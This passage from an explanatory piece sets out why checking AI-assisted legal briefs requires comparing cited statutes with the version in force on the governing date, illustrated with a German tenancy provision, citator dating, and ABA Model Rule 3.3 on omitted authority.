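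One Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", the country's free national database. But CanLII's coverage is generally complete only for decisions since 2001. Past legislation can be hard to access even for professionals, as Prior and colleagues found in Germany.

### What a check of past law adds

For example, a brief about the German tenant's email of 20 February 2025 argues that section 574b of the Civil Code requires an objection "in writing".

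| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the section exist? | Yes |
| Is the reference accurate? | Yes |
| Does the wording appear in a genuine text of the law? | Yes, in the version that ended on 31 December 2024 |
| Was that version in force on the governing date? | No |

Only the last check finds the error, and none of the five error types in the American study covers it. An automated checker could perhaps learn to catch it, since GPT-5 was good at spotting quotations with one or two changed words, and amendments are often that small. But the checker would have to compare the quotation with the right version of the law, which may not be the current one.

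To check a cited statute, a person has to record the event that determines which version applies and the date of that event, then find the text in force that day in a source that shows when that version began and ended. They also need to check the amending act for a later effective date or a transitional clause. Saving a dated copy of the text lets the court repeat the check.

A citator shows whether a later court has overruled a decision. Its warning sign reflects the decision's current status, so answering a question about an earlier year also requires the date of the overruling.

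None of these steps finds an authority that the brief left out. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to tell the court about controlling authority that they know is directly against their client, if the other side has not cited it. The rule does not help when a model omits a decision and the lawyer, never having searched for it, does not know it exists.
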